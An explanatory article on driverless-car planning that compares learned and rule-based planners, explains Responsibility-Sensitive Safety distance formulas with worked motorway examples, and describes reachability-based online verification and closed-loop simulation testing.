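# Safety envelopes and learned planners for driverless cars: what each guarantees and how they compare in simulation

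## What does a driving planner do, and what changes when the safety driver leaves?

A self-driving car senses the road, works out what is around it, chooses a manoeuvre and then operates its own steering, throttle and brakes. The planner is the software that uses a picture of the surroundings to choose the car's next manoeuvre or path. Engineers call the car it controls the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other traffic. In testing, a safety driver usually sits at the wheel, ready to take over when the software errs, but a growing number of cars now run without one. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had taken its driverless taxi service to 14 cities by early September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The largest robotaxi operator in China is Baidu's Apollo Go, according to *Chinas Baidu launches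 AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

Without a safety driver, software has to correct the planner's bad choices. One way to do this is with a safety envelope, a computable condition that separates permitted states or actions from forbidden ones and prescribes a response when the car breaches it. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the company Mobileye published in 2017.

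### One decision on a motorway

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a lorry 60 metres ahead in the same lane is travelling at 22 m/s. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so if neither vehicle changes speed or lane, they will collide in 7.5 seconds.

Perception software first turns camera images and often lidar (laser range measurements) into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and types. The planner in *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) receives the present and past positions of the car and of every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, along with a detailed map with lanes and stop lines, the state of the traffic lights, and the route. Prediction then estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. The lorry will probably hold its lane and speed, and a faster car in the left lane will draw level in about three seconds.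 The planner has to choose between slowing down behind the lorry, pulling out ahead of the faster car, and waiting for it to pass. Finally, control converts the choice into steering, throttle and braking.

The chain then runs again. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, describe the usual hand-over, in which a tracking controller works out a sequence of commands to follow the plan, carries out only the first, and then queries the planner again. In the two simulators they used, this happens every 250 or 100 milliseconds, so the ego vehicle would revise its plan between 30 and 75 times before it reached the lorry. One poor plan may do no harm, but a planner that makes the same mistake at every query will hit the lorry.

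Not every system is divided into these parts. *Closing the Loop* (2025) examines modular systems in which a learned predictor feeds a separate planner. The end-to-end policies that Zhang and colleagues study use a single network to turn camera images and a navigation command into a planned path. A safety envelope based on distances still needs a list of objects, so a car with an end-to-end policy has to run some perception alongside it.

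The plan may be a trajectory, meaning a timed series of future states. In the version that Vitelli and colleagues use, each state includes position, heading, speed, acceleration, path curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A discrete-action planner instead picks from a short list of actions, such as faster, slower, keep, lane left and lane right, and a lower-level controller turns "lane left" into steering angles. The list is too coarse to include edging half a metre away from a swaying trailer, but it is short enough for a checker to examine every option, which is impossible with an unlimited number of trajectories.

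### Rules, a learned policy, or a learned policy with a check

A planner built on hand-written rules scores candidate trajectories with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest cost. Engineers decide how heavily to penalise closeness to a lorry, hard braking and lost time. When the car behaves badly in a new situation, they add a term or change the weights, which Vitelli and colleagues consider expensive and hard to carry over to new cities. The advantage is that engineers can read the rules and trace a bad decision to a specific one.

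A learned policy replaces the cost function with a model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data or from practice. It improves with more data. But nobody can tell from its weights what it will do behind a lorry it has never seen, and behaving well on average doesn't guarantee that it will behave well in the next case.

The third design keeps the learned policy but checks each trajectory before the car drives it. In the system that Vitelli and colleagues built, a rule-based layer tests the trajectory for physical feasibility, traffic violations and likely collisions. If it fails, the layer substitutes the closest acceptable trajectory from a set of simple ones that keep speed, keep distance or stop. In simulation on recorded city scenes, the learned planner alone had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, a road edge or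 another road user. Adding the check reduced this to 4.6, but cases of the car lagging well behind the human driver's recorded progress rose from 213.9 to 277.0 per 1,000 miles. Vitelli and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mostly to the lack of a limit on how near the car could drive to the lane boundary and to errors in predicting what other road users would do. The check relies on these predictions, so errors in them limit how well it can prevent collisions.

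### How a policy learns to drive

Imitation learning trains a planner to copy human drivers. Vitelli and colleagues trained theirs on 300 hours of expert driving by reducing the distance between the positions it planned and the positions the human driver went on to occupy, with a penalty for jerky or sharply curving paths. Human drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. A planner that drifts slightly off the human's path therefore has fewer examples to copy and may drift further, a problem called covariate shift. The usual remedy, which this team also applied, is to displace the car artificially in the training data so that the data includes some recoveries.

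Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, because the policy learns by trial and error in a simulator. The state is the situation at one moment, which here means the two speeds, the gap to the lorry and the car's position in the left lane. An action is what the planner does next. The reward is a number the designers attach to each step, perhaps a small plus for progress and a large minus for a crash. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward if the planner takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

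Deep Q-learning, one of the methods that Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) review in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trains a neural network to estimate Q-values. After each step it computes a target,

*y* = *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over all the actions *a*′ available there, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training then moves the network's estimate for the action it took towards *y*. Take *γ* = 0.9 and some invented numbers for the lorry. Keeping speed earns 1 now but leads to a state close behind the lorry whose best Q-value is 2, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Moving left earns 0.8 now and leads to an open lane whose best Q-value is 8, which gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8. A planner with accurate estimates moves left.

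Finding that maximum is easy with five actions but harder when the steering angle can take any value, so planners that use deep Q-learning often have discrete actions. For continuous control, researchers commonly add a second network that outputs the action directly. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that more than 80% use methods that learn from experience without building a model of how traffic moves.

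A crash is treated as a penalty added to the other rewards. If the penalty is large and the simulator produces enough crashes, the policy will mostly avoid them. But Q-values are estimates, and they are likely to be least accurate in situations that were rare in training, which are also the ones where a wrong choice may do the most harm.

### What the safety driver did, and what replaces that person

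A safety driver watches the road with hands near the wheel and takes over when the software signals for help, or sooner if the car's behaviour looks wrong. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) says that the law required a safety driver inside every car tested on public roads until 2020. The handover to the human is called a disengagement. Waymo recorded 110 disengagements over 1.45 million miles in California in 2019, and 61 involved the car misperceiving its surroundings or mispredicting other road users. Uber and the British company Wayve still had a person at the wheel, ready to intervene, when they opened a taxi service in London in September 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

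*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers first steered or braked deliberately 2.72 seconds after the car's request, on average across studies. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These drivers were in partly automated cars and some were busy with other things, so a trained safety driver watching the road should probably be nearer the quick end. Either way, the typical response time is shorter than the seven and a half seconds before the lorry.

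Without a safety driver, the car needs onboard checks to catch the planner's bad choices and a fallback manoeuvre to replace them. The fallback is an action or trajectory that has already passed the checks, such as braking in lane. For slower problems, such as a failing sensor or a blocked road, the car can bring itself to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that professionals disagree about whether stopping is the right policy when it leaves the car in a line of traffic.

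People still help driverless cars, but from an office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the company's remote assistants answer requests from cars rather than watching them continuously, and that a car can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. Tesla, by contrast, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for the report *Remote Back Seat Operators* that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven companies the office questioned would disclose how often its cars need help.

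Remote help would come too late for the lorry, mainly because a person needs time to understand the scene. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a message and its answer take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the ego vehicle covers 9 to 15 metres in that time. In a laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), cited by Mutzenich and colleagues, people's awareness of the surrounding cars' positions levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. The ego vehicle travels 210 metres in seven seconds. The assistant also cannot begin until the car has recognised that it needs help, which will not happen if the planner makes a mistake with high confidence.

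Remote advice can also be wrong when there is plenty of time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured the senator's staff that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. It seems sensible to put remote advice through the same onboard checks as the planner's own choices.

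### Why planners face closed-loop tests

Developers need to know how a planner drives before it carries anyone. The cheap method is open-loop testing, which gives the planner each moment from recordings of human driving and measures how far its trajectory lies from the one the human drove. The planner's output does not affect what happens next in the recording. The most common measure, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) sets out, is average displacement error, the distance between planned and recorded positions averaged over the time steps.

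In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the car, and the planner must then respond to the situation that results. Testing this way on real roads puts other people at risk and requires a safety driver again, so most of it happens in simulation. Baidu says the simulator it launched in November 2026 can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in three years.

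Distance from a human's path doesn't measure whether a planner drives safely. Suppose the human in the recording overtook the lorry. A planner that drops back and follows the lorry at a safe distance scores an error of many metres. Another that overtakes along almost the same line as the human, but a metre too far to the right, scores well even though it would clip the lorry's corner. An open-loop test also can't reveal drift, because every step starts again from where the human was.

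When Vitelli and colleagues trained their planner on 300 hours of data instead of 5, its average displacement error at four seconds fell from 2.52 to 1.18 metres, yet the 300-hour version still had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles in closed loop. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that on nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, open-loop measures favour learned planners, while rule-based planners do well in closed loop.

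Zhang and colleagues found that, for one learned policy, plans from episodes that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres) than plans from episodes the car completed (2.0 metres). The two groups come from different situations, so this does not mean that staying close to the human path causes crashes. In a cleaner comparison, they smoothed the middle of each planned path and left its endpoint alone. This changed the average distance from the human path by about 3 centimetres, so the plans would have scored practically the same in an open-loop test before and after smoothing. But the closed-loop score, which combines route completion with safety and comfort, rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for one policy and from 27.8 to 37.3 for another.

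Better open-loop scores exist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight planners and finds that a composite score, which also counts collisions and progress, has a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. The sample is small, and the composite still ranks some planners in the wrong order. The collision component alone has a correlation of only 0.45. Planners that sacrifice progress for safety rank high on the open-loop benchmark but lose points in closed loop for driving too slowly or running out of time.

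## How does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety compute a safe distance?

A safety envelope that forbids too much can make a car slow and hesitant. When Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed RSS in 2017, they wanted rules strict enough to support a mathematical proof but loose enough for ordinary traffic. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and used numbers to define what is reasonable, which the law doesn't do exactly.

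*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) lists the five informal principles behind the calculation. A driver must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. Right of way is given by other drivers, so a driver entitled to it must still not drive into someone who hasn't yielded. A driver must also take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another.

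RSS makes a principle checkable by pairing a condition with a proper response, a manoeuvre that is usually braking. The condition may refer only to what is true now, such as positions and speeds. Hasuo requires that if the condition holds when the car begins the proper response, the car will not collide. The computer therefore doesn't have to simulate everything the surrounding traffic might do.

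Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that the ego vehicle never causes a crash. No rule of this kind can keep a car out of every crash. For example, if the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a motorway with cars on every side, and the cars beside it steer inwards, it has nowhere to go. The only way to rule this out is never to drive. Under RSS, each driver may assume that the others keep within certain limits, such as how hard they brake, and must keep within those limits too.

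Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules to crash types from the US road safety regulator and concludes that a self-driving car using RSS will never cause an accident, whatever planner it has. This is partly true by definition, because RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to make the proper response. The conclusion also does not cover crashes that others cause. Qi (2024) argues in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety on roads shared with human drivers.

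### The following distance, term by term

Time to collision, the obvious measure of danger, ignores what the vehicle in front might do next. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gave 7.5 seconds for the lorry in the earlier example. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. An automatic emergency brake that acts when two seconds remain would not act until the gap had shrunk to 2 centimetres.

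RSS assumes a worst case, within limits, in which the car ahead brakes hard without warning. The ego vehicle takes a moment to react, may be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The safe distance is the initial gap the ego vehicle needs to stop without hitting that car.

Let the ego vehicle's speed be *v* and the leader's *u*. The response time *ρ* is the longest the ego vehicle might take to start braking after the leader does. During this time, its planner may do anything, so the formula assumes that the vehicle accelerates at the maximum rate *a*. By the end of the response time, it has travelled *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reached a speed of *v* + *aρ*.

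The ego vehicle then brakes at a rate *b*, which takes a further (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*. RSS calls *b* the minimum braking rate because the car must brake at least this hard. The name can mislead, since Hasuo describes the same quantity as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The leader also needs some distance to stop, and this works in the ego vehicle's favour. If *B* is the hardest braking that the ego vehicle has to expect from the leader, the leader travels at least *u*² / 2*B*. Subtracting this gives the safe distance:

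*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*.

If the result is negative, which can happen when the leader is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but this also rules out a collision while both are still moving, provided that *b* is smaller than *B*. Once the cars have reached the same speed, the leader slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. This argument fails if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the leader. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the following rule prevents collisions.

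### What the distance depends on

Hasuo gives example values from *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues. The response time is 0.3 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking values are 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the leader.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. During the response time, the ego vehicle covers 9.09 metres, including 9 centimetres from acceleration, and reaches 30.6 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 117.05 metres. The leader stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 9.09 + 117.05 − 56.25, or about 69.9 metres. Drivers in many countries learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 metres at this speed.

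Changing one value at a time gives very different answers:

| Change from the example values | Safe distance at 30 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 m | 2.3 s |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² | 30.9 m | 1.0 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 102.8 m | 3.4 s |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s² | 51.1 m | 1.7 s |
| No acceleration before braking | 65.3 m | 2.2 s |

Most of the 69.9 metres comes from the assumption that the ego vehicle brakes half as hard as the leader, and little comes from reaction time. Even if both cars started braking at the same instant, the ego vehicle would need 112.5 metres to stop and the leader 56.25, so the safe distance would still be 56.25 metres. If the ego vehicle were guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² as well, 11.4 metres would be enough.

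A modern car on a dry road can brake much harder than 4 m/s². The low value spares the passengers hard braking and leaves some braking capacity in reserve. Suppose the engineers assume that leaders never brake harder than 6 m/s², so the car follows at 51.1 metres, and then a leader brakes at 8 m/s². The RSS proof no longer applies, but the ego vehicle would avoid the crash by braking at about 4.8 m/s² instead of 4, which it can probably do. Raising the ego vehicle's assumed braking to 6 m/s² more than halves the gap and uses up part of this reserve.

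A longer response time increases the safe distance by more than the extra distance the car travels in that time. At 30 m/s, an extra tenth of a second takes the ego vehicle 3 metres further but adds about 4.6 metres to the safe distance, because the formula also allows for the car accelerating for longer. This matters when a car sends its trajectory planning to a computer outside the vehicle, which saves energy but lengthens the response time. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, describe a system that repeats the RSS check with the longer time and uses the remote planner only while the gap is still safe. With the example values and a response time of 1 second for the remote planner, a car 80 metres behind its leader would have to plan on board.

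The safe distance also grows faster than the speed, because braking distances depend on the square of the speed. With the example values, the safe distance at 15 m/s is 20.9 metres, a time gap of 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s the time gap is 2.3 seconds. By this standard, a fixed time gap would be too long in town or too short on the motorway.

For the lorry 60 metres ahead at 22 m/s, the example values give a safe distance of 95.9 metres. The ego vehicle, still doing 30 m/s, should have responded four and a half seconds earlier. Changing only the ego vehicle's braking value, to 6 m/s², reduces the safe distance to 56.9 metres, so the situation remains safe for another 0.4 seconds.

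The ego vehicle cannot know how hard the leader will brake, so RSS assumes a maximum, *B*. Setting *B* very high makes the assumption almost impossible to violate. With no limit, the formula allows for a leader that stops instantly, and the ego vehicle would have to stay 126 metres behind a car moving at the same speed. The proposers of RSS rejected this option because traffic could not flow normally. Permissiveness, meaning how much useful driving an envelope still allows, depends heavily on how unlikely an event must be before the car may ignore it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) warn in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that allowing for the worst roads and vehicles may reduce permissiveness considerably.

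### What the car must do when the gap is too short

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the ego vehicle must make the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the distance is unsafe. The leader must not brake harder than *B*.

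The braking is often brief. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the gap falls just below 69.9 metres, the following car can lower the safe distance to 62.1 metres by slowing to 29 m/s, which takes a quarter of a second at 4 m/s². It has to keep braking only if the leader is slowing down.

The ego vehicle performs the check separately for each nearby vehicle. Each failed check limits the ego vehicle's acceleration, and it obeys the strictest limit. This works because the rule for following another car never requires speeding up. If RSS also required drivers to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind, the car might have to brake for one neighbour and accelerate for another, and the computer would have to consider all the vehicles together.

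Sudden braking at 4 m/s² is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adapt RSS for cars with human drivers and let the braking build up gradually. They replace the ego vehicle's stopping distance in the formula with the distance it needs under this gentler braking. The proof still holds, but the car has to start braking earlier. If braking builds up evenly to 4 m/s² over one second, stopping from 30 m/s takes 127.3 metres instead of 112.5, so the safe distance grows by almost 15 metres. They consider the longer distance worthwhile partly because false alarms do less harm when the braking is gentle, so the system can react to more of what it detects.

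### Sideways distance and cut-ins

Cars in neighbouring lanes drive side by side all the time, so RSS needs a sideways distance as well. The worst case here is that both cars steer towards each other for the length of the response time and then cancel their sideways movement. Suppose a car drifts towards its neighbour at a sideways speed *w*, accelerates sideways at no more than *s* and cancels the movement at a rate of at least *c*. It covers

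*wρ* + ½*sρ*² + (*w* + *sρ*)² / 2*c*.

The safe sideways distance is the sum of this quantity for the two cars, plus a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line. With invented values of 1 m/s² for both *s* and *c*, a response time of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 20 centimetres, two cars going straight ahead need 38 centimetres between them. If one starts changing lanes towards the other at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, they need 1.48 metres.

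A situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. A car alongside in the next lane is too close lengthwise but far enough away sideways, and a car 100 metres ahead in the same lane has no sideways separation but is far enough ahead.

The proper response depends on whether the lengthwise or the sideways distance became too short last. When the ego vehicle closes in on a leader in its own lane, the sideways distance is already too short, so the lengthwise distance is the last to become unsafe and the ego vehicle must brake. When two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance becomes too short last. Both cars must then stop moving towards each other, but neither has to brake.

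The safe distance also determines when a cut-in is reckless. A driver may move into a lane if the longitudinal gap to the car behind is already safe, and the car behind must then keep its distance. A driver who starts to move over when the gap is too short must break off the manoeuvre.

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to pull out from behind the lorry. The faster car in the left lane is doing 35 m/s and will draw level in three seconds, so it is about 15 metres behind. With the example values for the faster car's braking and reaction time, the safe distance between them is 113 metres. If a human is driving the faster car and needs a full second to respond, the safe distance is 151 metres. The actual gap is clearly too short, so the ego vehicle must wait. But the same rule also forbids it to pull out 100 metres ahead of the faster car, which many drivers would do without hesitation.

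When someone else cuts in recklessly, the rules so far do not require the ego vehicle to brake, since the other driver should have turned back. Under the fifth principle, if the other driver carries on, the ego vehicle looks for an evasive manoeuvre, which may be braking, steering away or both. It assumes that the other car will continue as it is when judging whether a manoeuvre will work. The manoeuvre must avoid the collision and end in a situation that is no longer dangerous, without breaking the rules towards anyone else, for example by swerving into a third car.

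### Junctions and hidden road users

At a junction, the sideways rule would make cars on the main road brake for every car approaching from a side street, because the side-street cars are moving quickly across the main road's path. RSS therefore gives each route a priority. The situation is safe, and traffic on the main road may drive normally, as long as the car on the side street could still accelerate for the response time, brake at the minimum rate and stop before entering the main road. When neither car could stop in time, the situation can still be safe if one car is far enough ahead for the other to brake behind it, or if the two are certain to cross the shared area at different times.

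A green light gives the ego vehicle priority, but if it has room to stop, it must still do so for a car that ran a red light and is stuck in the middle of the junction.

Hidden road users are harder to handle, because the car has no position or speed to put into the formula. RSS lets it assume a reasonable top speed for hidden traffic, which depends on the road and on who has priority. Without that limit, the car would never leave a side street, because a vehicle might be approaching behind any building at any speed. With it, the car can creep forward slowly enough that any vehicle within the limit will come into view while there is still time to respond. The car may also assume a limit on how fast a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked bus. These limits have to be realistic, because the car will hit people if they are too low and crawl past every parked vehicle if they are too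 high.

RSS also allows the ego vehicle to assume that hidden drivers behave properly towards one another. Suppose it follows a van that hides a stationary car, and the van swerves aside at the last moment. The ego vehicle was at a safe distance from the moving van but not from the stationary car, so it may be unable to avoid a crash by braking or swerving. It is not at fault under RSS, because it was entitled to assume that the van was keeping a safe distance too. The alternative is to leave enough room to stop for an obstacle directly in front of every vehicle it follows. At 30 m/s this takes 45 metres, even with braking of 10 m/s² and without allowing for reaction time, and drivers on busy motorways often follow more closely.

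### Choosing the values from human driving

The formula is the same everywhere, so most of the judgement goes into choosing its parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that map data on how people drive on each road could help regulators set the rules for that road. Researchers have mostly tried to fit the values to naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of everyday driving.

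Much of this work uses the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) extracts 6,146 episodes in which one car followed another, and classes 5,923 as normal and 223 as safety-critical. It uses the normal episodes to test how RSS affects performance and the critical ones to test how it affects safety. Its simulated cars use two kinds of control: the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a driver accelerates and brakes behind another car, and model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short series of commands.

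A later account of this research, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following* (2025), calls the original RSS overly conservative and shortens its safe distance, aiming not to reduce safety. Among other terms, it changes the maximum acceleration during the response time. At 30 m/s with the example values, removing this acceleration altogether shortens the distance by 4.6 metres if the car responds in 0.3 seconds and by 16.5 metres if it takes a full second. This seems a reasonable term to reduce, because a planner can be told not to accelerate hard towards the car in front but cannot control how hard that car brakes.

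Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a simulator to calibrate and test RSS on 200 cut-ins from the Shanghai recordings, all of them cases where the time to collision fell below 3 seconds. A safe distance matters most in these close calls, but values fitted to them may not suit the ordinary cut-ins that a car meets many times a day.

*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* treats calibration as an optimisation problem and uses both safe and critical driving, so it does not need a large collection of crashes. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how other vehicles will move, estimates separate acceleration and braking limits from data for each kind of traffic scene. On motorways it uses a response time of 0.8 seconds, which would raise the safe distance at 30 m/s from 69.9 to 93.2 metres if the other example values stayed the same.

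Recordings of human driving can show what response times and gaps people find normal, but they are a poor guide to the hardest braking a leader might do, because drivers rarely brake that hard. Setting *B* from everyday braking gives short, natural-looking gaps that fail in the rare emergency they are meant for. Calibrating to match human gaps will also reproduce human tailgating, which is unsafe even though most drivers who do it avoid a crash because the car in front seldom stops suddenly.

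### What large gaps do to traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as a way to reduce crashes without slowing traffic. They note that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens every journey by 66%, whereas RSS acts only when a driver is careless. But if RSS classes ordinary following as careless, it will act often. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) report that RSS leads to large following distances, which make traffic less efficient. They propose a modified version for adaptive cruise control.

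Keeping the RSS distance could reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this distance at 30 m/s, the example values allow about 1,440 cars an hour in each lane, whereas a busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000. Changing only the ego vehicle's braking to 6 m/s² raises the figure to about 3,010, and changing only the response time to 1 second lowers it to about 1,000. At 15 m/s, the example values allow about 2,080 cars an hour, because halving the speed cuts the safe distance by more than half. A motorway full of such cars would therefore have to slow down to carry heavy traffic.

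Safe distances also matter when changing lanes. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, sets the minimum distance between an automated car and the vehicle behind it in the lane it is entering. The distance must give that vehicle 0.4 seconds to react and room to slow at 3 m/s² to the automated car's speed, with a one-second gap remaining. If the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s and the vehicle behind at 35 m/s, the regulation requires 36 metres, while RSS with the example values requires 113 metres. RSS requires more because its calculation also allows for the automated car making an emergency stop immediately after changing lanes.

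*Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2024) compared the UN distance with 7,832 lane changes from highD, a set of recordings from six sites on German motorways near Cologne. In 43% of the lane changes, the driver crossed the lane marking with a smaller gap than the regulation would allow an automated car. The RSS example values are much stricter, so they would presumably rule out considerably more.

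In dense traffic, the lanes where more than half of the lane changes fell short of the UN distance also carried fewer vehicles. Drivers who cut in may reduce the flow by forcing others to brake, which sends a wave of braking back through the lane. Congestion may also make drivers impatient, so that they cut in more closely. Mattas and colleagues could not tell from the recordings which explanation was right, so they used simulation.

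They modelled the most congested of the recordings, a 434-metre stretch over about 20 minutes in which 13.6% of the vehicles were lorries. Vehicles followed one another according to the IDM, and automated cars changed lanes only when the UN rule allowed it. The team raised the share of automated cars from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points and ran each case 30 times. Traffic was less dense even when only 20% of the cars were automated. As the share increased, average speed rose sharply and flow rose slightly. The average number of lane changes stayed about the same even though each one had to meet a stricter condition, perhaps because smoother traffic left more usable gaps.

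This is good evidence that a minimum gap for lane changes need not slow traffic and may help it, but it does not settle whether the same is true of RSS. The simulation varied only the lane-changing rule, and automated and human-driven vehicles followed the vehicle ahead in the same way. It tested a distance about a third of what RSS would require in the example above. All the lane changes were optional, whereas a driver who must reach an exit cannot wait indefinitely for the right gap.

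Following gaps cause a further problem in mixed traffic, because human drivers see a gap of 70 metres as room to move in. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of it at the same speed, the ego vehicle is left 32 metres behind a new leader. It has to restore more than 37 metres before it can match the leader's speed again. If it drives just 2 m/s slower, this takes about 19 seconds, and in dense traffic another car may well have moved in by then. The ego vehicle keeps falling back, and the cars behind it have to slow down too. Braking harder would restore the gap faster but increase the risk of a collision from behind.

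A wider choice of proper responses could make the gaps smaller. Hasuo describes an extension of RSS in which the car may either brake behind the vehicle ahead or swerve around it if it brakes, so the car can safely follow more closely. But swerving requires free space in the next lane, which is often missing in dense traffic, where shorter gaps would help most.

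## What other methods compute a safety envelope?

RSS has a formula for following distance and rules for cut-ins, junctions and hidden road users. Other methods use a model of how vehicles can move to compute which actions are still safe. The examples below return to the ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s with a lorry 60 metres ahead at 22 m/s. They assume that the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² in an emergency and that the lorry never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The ego vehicle then needs 75 metres to stop, and the lorry needs at least 30.25 metres.

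### Reachable sets and online verification

A reachable set contains all the positions a vehicle could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its motion. Suppose the lorry can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Measured from the ego vehicle's present position, the lorry's rear end after *t* seconds lies somewhere between

60 + 22*t* − ½ · 8*t*² and 60 + 22*t* + ½ · 1*t*²

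metres, and the lower limit stays at 90.25 metres once the lorry could have stopped. After one second this stretch is 4.5 metres long. After three seconds it is 40 metres long. A plan is safe if the ego vehicle stays out of every other road user's set at every moment.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) tested an early version of this check on a real car. Because the sets grow so quickly, few plans lasting several seconds would pass. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) therefore checks only the first part of the planner's trajectory, together with a fallback manoeuvre that continues from it. The fallback must stop the car somewhere it is allowed to stop, such as the right-hand lane well away from a junction. If both parts pass in time, the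 car starts the new plan. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed, including the fallback if necessary.

The proof works by induction. The car starts parked, which is safe. A new plan replaces the old one only if it also ends in a safe stop, so the car always has a collision-free way to stop, whatever the planner proposes. This holds as long as the other road users stay within their sets.

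Suppose the planner wants to hold 30 m/s behind the lorry and the software checks the plan every 0.3 seconds. The plan passes only if the car can travel another 9 metres and then stop in 75, even if the lorry starts braking immediately. That takes 84 metres. At first 90.25 metres are available, but the gap shrinks by 2.4 metres between checks. At the fourth check, after 0.9 seconds, only 83.05 metres are available, so the plan fails and the car begins its fallback.

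In this example, the smallest gap that passes is 53.75 metres. RSS with the same braking values and a response time of 0.3 seconds requires 56.9 metres, because it allows for the planner accelerating before the car brakes. Online verification doesn't need this allowance because the software has the plan as input. Otherwise the two calculations are the same for one vehicle following another. The methods differ more at junctions and in lane changes, where online verification uses reachable sets instead of RSS's separate rules.

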